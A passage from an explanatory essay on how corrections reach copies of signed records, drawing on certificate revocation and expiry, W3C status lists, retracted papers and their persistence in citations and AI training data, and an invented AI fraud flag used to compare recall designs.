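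A valid signature shows that the issuer made the record, not that the record is true. It also fixes the contents, so if the person disputes the assessment a week later, the copies already sent will still describe it as undisputed. Recipients therefore still have to look up the record's current status, and the record needs to include an address where they can do so.

### How browsers learn that a certificate is bad

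When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, which is a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that web address. The browser checks the signature and the validity dates. If a thief copies the bank's secret key, he can pose as the bank until the certificate expires, so the authority has to revoke it early.

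*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) describes two established ways for a certificate authority to announce that it has withdrawn a certificate. The authority can publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial number of every certificate it has withdrawn. A browser has to download the whole file to check one certificate. The list for a typical certificate was 51 KB, but some were as large as 76 MB. The other way is a live status check, known as OCSP, in which the browser sends the authority one serial number and receives the answer "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This uses far less data, but the page has to wait for the reply, and the authority learns which site the visitor is about to open.

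Website certificates should be easy to recall, because every certificate has a serial number, almost all of them state where to check their status, and a few browser makers control most of the software that needs to do the checking. Liu and colleagues analysed 74 scans of the internet that the security company Rapid7 made between October 2013 and March 2015. They found about 5.1 million valid website certificates, more than 8% of which the issuing authorities had revoked. They then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 cases in which certificates had been revoked in different ways. No browser made all the necessary checks, and none of the mobile browsers they managed to test made any. Google's Chrome relied mostly on a list that Google had selected and sent out with the browser, and this list contained 0.35% of all revocations.

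Most browsers also accepted a certificate when they could get no answer about its status. Browser makers had a sensible reason for this, since a fault at one authority would otherwise make thousands of websites unreachable. But an attacker who controls a café's wireless network can block the status check, so the protection disappears just when the visitor needs it. Most software that makes live checks still "fails open" in this way, according to ISRG's *Intent to End OCSP Service*. (ISRG is the non-profit organisation behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates.)

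A bank that looks up fraud flags at their source would face the same choice whenever the issuer's system was down. It could treat the customer as clear, make her wait, or use the last answer it had saved, which is tempting but means relying on a copy again.

### Why the industry turned to expiry dates

In April 2025 the certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, with support from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027, according to UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025). The 47-day limit starts on 15 March 2029.

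According to the ballot, a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable over time. Revocation depends on several parties doing their part, and they often don't, even when the rules require an authority to revoke within 24 hours. Browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The ballot also reduced how long an authority may reuse its earlier proof that the applicant controls the web address, from 398 days to 10. Without that change, an authority could have renewed a certificate every 47 days based on a check it had made a year before.

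Let's Encrypt switched off its live checks on 6 August 2025, mainly to protect privacy. An authority that answers these checks could be legally compelled to collect people's browsing records, as Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists, and since January 2026 it has offered all its users certificates that last 160 hours. A thief who steals the key to one of these has less than a week to use it, even if browsers never receive notice of the theft. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says that these certificates remain optional because not every site has automated its renewals. The default is still 90 days, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028.

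Recall has also improved since 2015. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of every revoked certificate that appears in public certificate logs and refreshes it every 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. The browser checks certificates on the user's own computer, so nobody else learns which sites the user visits. The downloads total about 300 KB a day. Mozilla turned the system on for all desktop users in version 137, and it reached Android phones in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox security privacy newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). Chrome's list still holds only about 1% of revocations, by Mozilla's count. Mozilla's method depends on a public register of certificates, and a register of suspected fraudsters should not be public.

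Expiry also suits certificates better than it suits judgments about people. When a site's certificate expires, visitors see a warning, so the owner has a strong reason to renew it, and software can do so in seconds. The site also sends its certificate again whenever a browser makes a new connection, so an old one soon drops out of use. A fraud flag is stored in the recipient's own database, where its expiry produces no warning unless somebody writes software to produce one. The recipient may also prefer to keep the flag, as London police officers did when they moved names from the gang list to their own drives.

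### A status list that hides which record someone is checking

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published *Bitstring Status List* in May 2025. The standard is for digital credentials, such as a driving licence or degree certificate carried on a phone. It lets a bar check whether a customer's licence has been withdrawn without asking the licensing agency about that customer, so the agency doesn't learn where the customer drinks.

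1. The agency keeps a long row of ones and zeros, with at least 131,072 places.
2. It gives each licence a place in the row, preferably at random, and writes the place number and the web address of the row into the signed licence.
3. A zero at that place means that the licence is valid. To revoke the licence, the agency changes the zero to a one.
4. The bar's software downloads the whole row and reads the right place itself.

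The agency can see that somebody fetched the row, but not which of the 131,072 places they wanted to read. The row is small because a long run of zeros compresses well, and the bar can save it and reuse it for other customers for a while. A dishonest agency could defeat this privacy protection by giving one person her own row and watching who fetches it. The protection is also weaker if few of the places are in use.

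An issuer of fraud flags could publish its corrections in the same way. It would not need to know who held copies, because any holder with the place number could find the current status. That would have helped the Dutch tax authority, which had no list of recipients to notify. The standard also lets an issuer mark a record as suspended, or give it a short message instead of a yes or no, which could show that a flag was under dispute. Anyone who has seen a licence can keep checking its status, which is a drawback for the driver, but recipients of a fraud flag ought to keep checking.

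The list helps only holders who kept the place number and whose software reads the list. The 2015 browser tests suggest that many would not check it unless checking were automatic.

### After a journal retracts a paper

When a journal retracts a paper, it announces that nobody should rely on it, usually because of errors or misconduct. Authors cite the papers they use, so many of a paper's recipients are publicly listed, unlike those of a watchlist.

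The fullest evidence on how authors cite retracted papers comes from *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022). Hsiao and Schneider took 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, an American index of biomedical research, and used software to find the passages citing them in about two million open-access articles. They counted only citations made after the calendar year of the retraction, to avoid blaming authors whose articles were already in press. Of 13,252 passages, 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Authors do better with notorious papers. In an earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 72% of citations made between 2011 and 2018 to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction. This suggests that many authors will mention a retraction if they know about it.

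Retractions seem to reduce how often papers are cited. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations as the others in each of the five years before the retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the year after that. Some of the fall may reflect doubts that had spread before the notice. A 2026 preprint about 172 papers by one nutrition researcher found that notices made little difference to citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026). That finding covers a single author, and journals had taken an average of five years to publish the notices, by which time citations had probably peaked. The researchers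 also said that some publishers had posted warnings on the papers' web pages that never reached the indexes where other scientists search.

Two randomised trials tested whether it helps to write to the people who hold the copies. In the larger one, *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. In early 2024 their program, RetractoBot, sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited the articles in one group. Over the next year, both groups of articles received new citations at almost the same rate. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 81% had not known about the retractions before the email. But the program could email only people who had already cited an article, and most of that year's new citations probably came from others.

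The smaller trial looked at whether recipients correct the copies they already have. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, found 88 medical reviews and guidelines that relied on 27 retracted clinical trials. They judged that 45 of the 88 would probably reach different findings without those trials. They sent up to three emails about each of 86 publications and got replies about 44. A year later, only nine had published a correction. Emailing three authors instead of one produced more replies but no more corrections. The researchers concluded that such emails are inadequate and that journals should mark these publications until their authors resolve the problem.

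Patients can be affected when copies of a retracted result aren't corrected. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials into 847 reviews that had pooled their results with those of other trials. When they recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials, the treatment's apparent effect reversed direction in 8.4% of them. Sixty-eight of the reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted supplied evidence to 157 guideline documents. A doctor who follows one of these documents may never see the trial's name or its retraction notice. Some copies don't name the source at all. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of one retracted paper in which researchers examined 161 articles that cited papers citing it. Twenty-three relied on the retracted paper's information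 without citing it, so a search for its title would not have found them.

Cabanac and Weber-Boer report in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences* that the number of biomedical articles citing already retracted work rose from 674 in 2005 (about 0.2% of articles) to 13,927 in 2024 (about 1.4%), partly because journals now retract far more papers. They want publishers to check every reference list before publication. This means looking up at the source whether each cited work has been retracted, while an editor can still refuse the article.

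Automatic warnings also help where nobody is in charge. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, studied 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. About 72% needed repair, and these stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years. Editors fixed citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. The flags were not assigned at random, so other differences may explain part of the faster repair.

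### Labels that software can read

Retracted papers also end up in the text that developers use to train AI models. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that about 12,200 retracted papers are in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers made for this purpose. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

Gracia also ran an experiment relevant to signed records. He took 59 passages of EU law that contained a serious error, together with their official corrections, and asked five language models which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected text 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the right one in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest did so in 65%. The labelled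 test was easy, because the label practically gave the answer, but it shows that the larger models can use a status label if they receive it. Similarly, AI agents were less overconfident when they received a signal of earlier uncertainty. Gracia proposes that every document in a training collection should have a field pointing to any correction or retraction, but he did not test whether such a field would change what a model learns in training.

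The best-known format for signed origin records is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that supports it attaches a signed statement to an image, recording or document, naming the tool that made the file and any recorded edits. If the chatbot and the reporting system in the Chinese ship case had both supported such a format, a commander might have seen that AI had drafted the report, but not necessarily that the chatbot had inferred the nuclear cargo. The statement is also attached to the file, so when Justin Fox pasted ChatGPT's sentences into a grant spreadsheet, any record attached to the original answer would not have been copied with them.

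An AI assessment of a person needs fields that a picture does not. The invented example below describes a flag for suspected fraud that a payments company's software placed on Samira, a decorator.

| Field | Entry | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Possible duplicate invoice | See that this is less than an accusation of fraud |
| Made by | Fraud model, version 4; no staff review | Ask for a person to look |
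| Evidence | Two invoices of the same amount, both dated 28 December | Compare them |
| Confidence | 62%, from past cases that staff have checked | Decide that this is too weak for a refusal |
| Issued and expires | 1 January; 31 January | Stop using it |
| Status | Address and place number in a status list | Check for a correction or dispute |
| Appeals | Telephone number and email address | Tell Samira where to object |

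The confidence figure is useful only if the company has tested the model on cases with known answers. The last field takes almost no effort to include and could matter most to Samira, who would otherwise have to work out which company to call.

### One flag, 20 copies

The company sends Samira's flag to 5 recipients, and each passes it to 3 more. On 11 January an employee sees that the invoices are for two different rooms and corrects the record. If a notice succeeds at each step with probability 0.8, as in the calculation at the start, an average of 6.4 of the 20 copies will still be wrong.

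Now suppose that 3 of the 15 second-step copies are notes that staff typed by hand, such as "suspected fraudster, avoid", rather than database entries. These notes have no expiry date or reference number. A notice can still prompt someone to correct a note, with the same chance of success as for any other second-step copy, so on average 3 × 0.36, or about 1.1 notes, stay wrong.

The table gives the average number of wrong copies under four designs. The last column gives the total number of days that wrong copies stay in use during the 355 days after the correction. The figures are calculated as if notices took effect at once, databases always applied the expiry date and every recipient with a reference number checked it.

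| Design | Wrong copies on 11 January | Wrong copies from 31 January | Wrong copy-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices alone | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2,272 |
| Notices and 30-day expiry | 6.4 | 1.1 | 490 |
| Source look-up alone | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1,065 |
| Source look-up and notices | 1.1 | 1.1 | 383 |

Expiry removes every database entry that the notices missed, but only after 20 more days in which Samira could lose a contract. Look-up corrects all 17 database entries at once. But used alone, it doesn't correct the three notes, and over the year it leaves more than twice as much error in use as notices with expiry, so a company that installs a look-up system should still send notices. The notes account for most of the remaining error in the second design and all of it in the fourth, so a rule against typing up the finding could do more good than better software.

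The expiry date works this well only if each recipient copies the original date. If a recipient that gets the flag from another recipient starts a new 30-day period when it arrives, some copies could last until the end of February.

If nobody at the company looks at the invoices on 11 January, however, there is no correction to announce, and a look-up returns the wrong flag to everyone who asks. Only the expiry date then forces the company to consider Samira again, and this helps only if it considers new evidence. The same software reading the same two invoices will produce the same flag on 31 January, just as the hiring software would misread Lena's CV for every employer. This is why the certificate industry shortened how long the proof behind a certificate can be used, as well as how long the certificate lasts.

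### What the mechanisms cannot reach

A screenshot of the flag in a messaging group shows the finding and perhaps the date, but no program will check it against a status list. No system can delete what a bank clerk remembers about Samira, either. A rule can limit the damage by allowing staff to refuse a customer only on the basis of an answer obtained that day, and requiring them to save that answer with their decision. A memory or a screenshot would then not be enough to justify a refusal. An auditor could also see from the saved answer what the clerk knew when she refused.

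The recipient log is sensitive because it shows that somebody suspected Samira of fraud, and it lists her bank, her insurer and the firms that considered hiring her. A thief could use it, and a court could order the company to produce it. Live look-ups create a more revealing log, because each query shows the time and the organisation that made it. If a letting agent checks on Tuesday, the company learns that she is probably looking for a flat. A status list avoids this, but then the company cannot tell her who holds copies, which data protection law may require it to do. A reasonable compromise is to log the organisations that received the flag but not their later checks, let staff open the log only for a recall or at Samira's request, and delete it once the time for legal claims has passed.

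Re-assessment also costs money. An issuer with 10,000 active flags and a 30-day expiry would have to review about 120,000 flags a year. At ten minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time staff. Many issuers would let the software renew the flags automatically, which would make the expiry date nearly useless. A cheaper policy is to let weak flags lapse unless somebody thinks they are worth reviewing, and to set later expiry dates for findings that a person has checked against the evidence.
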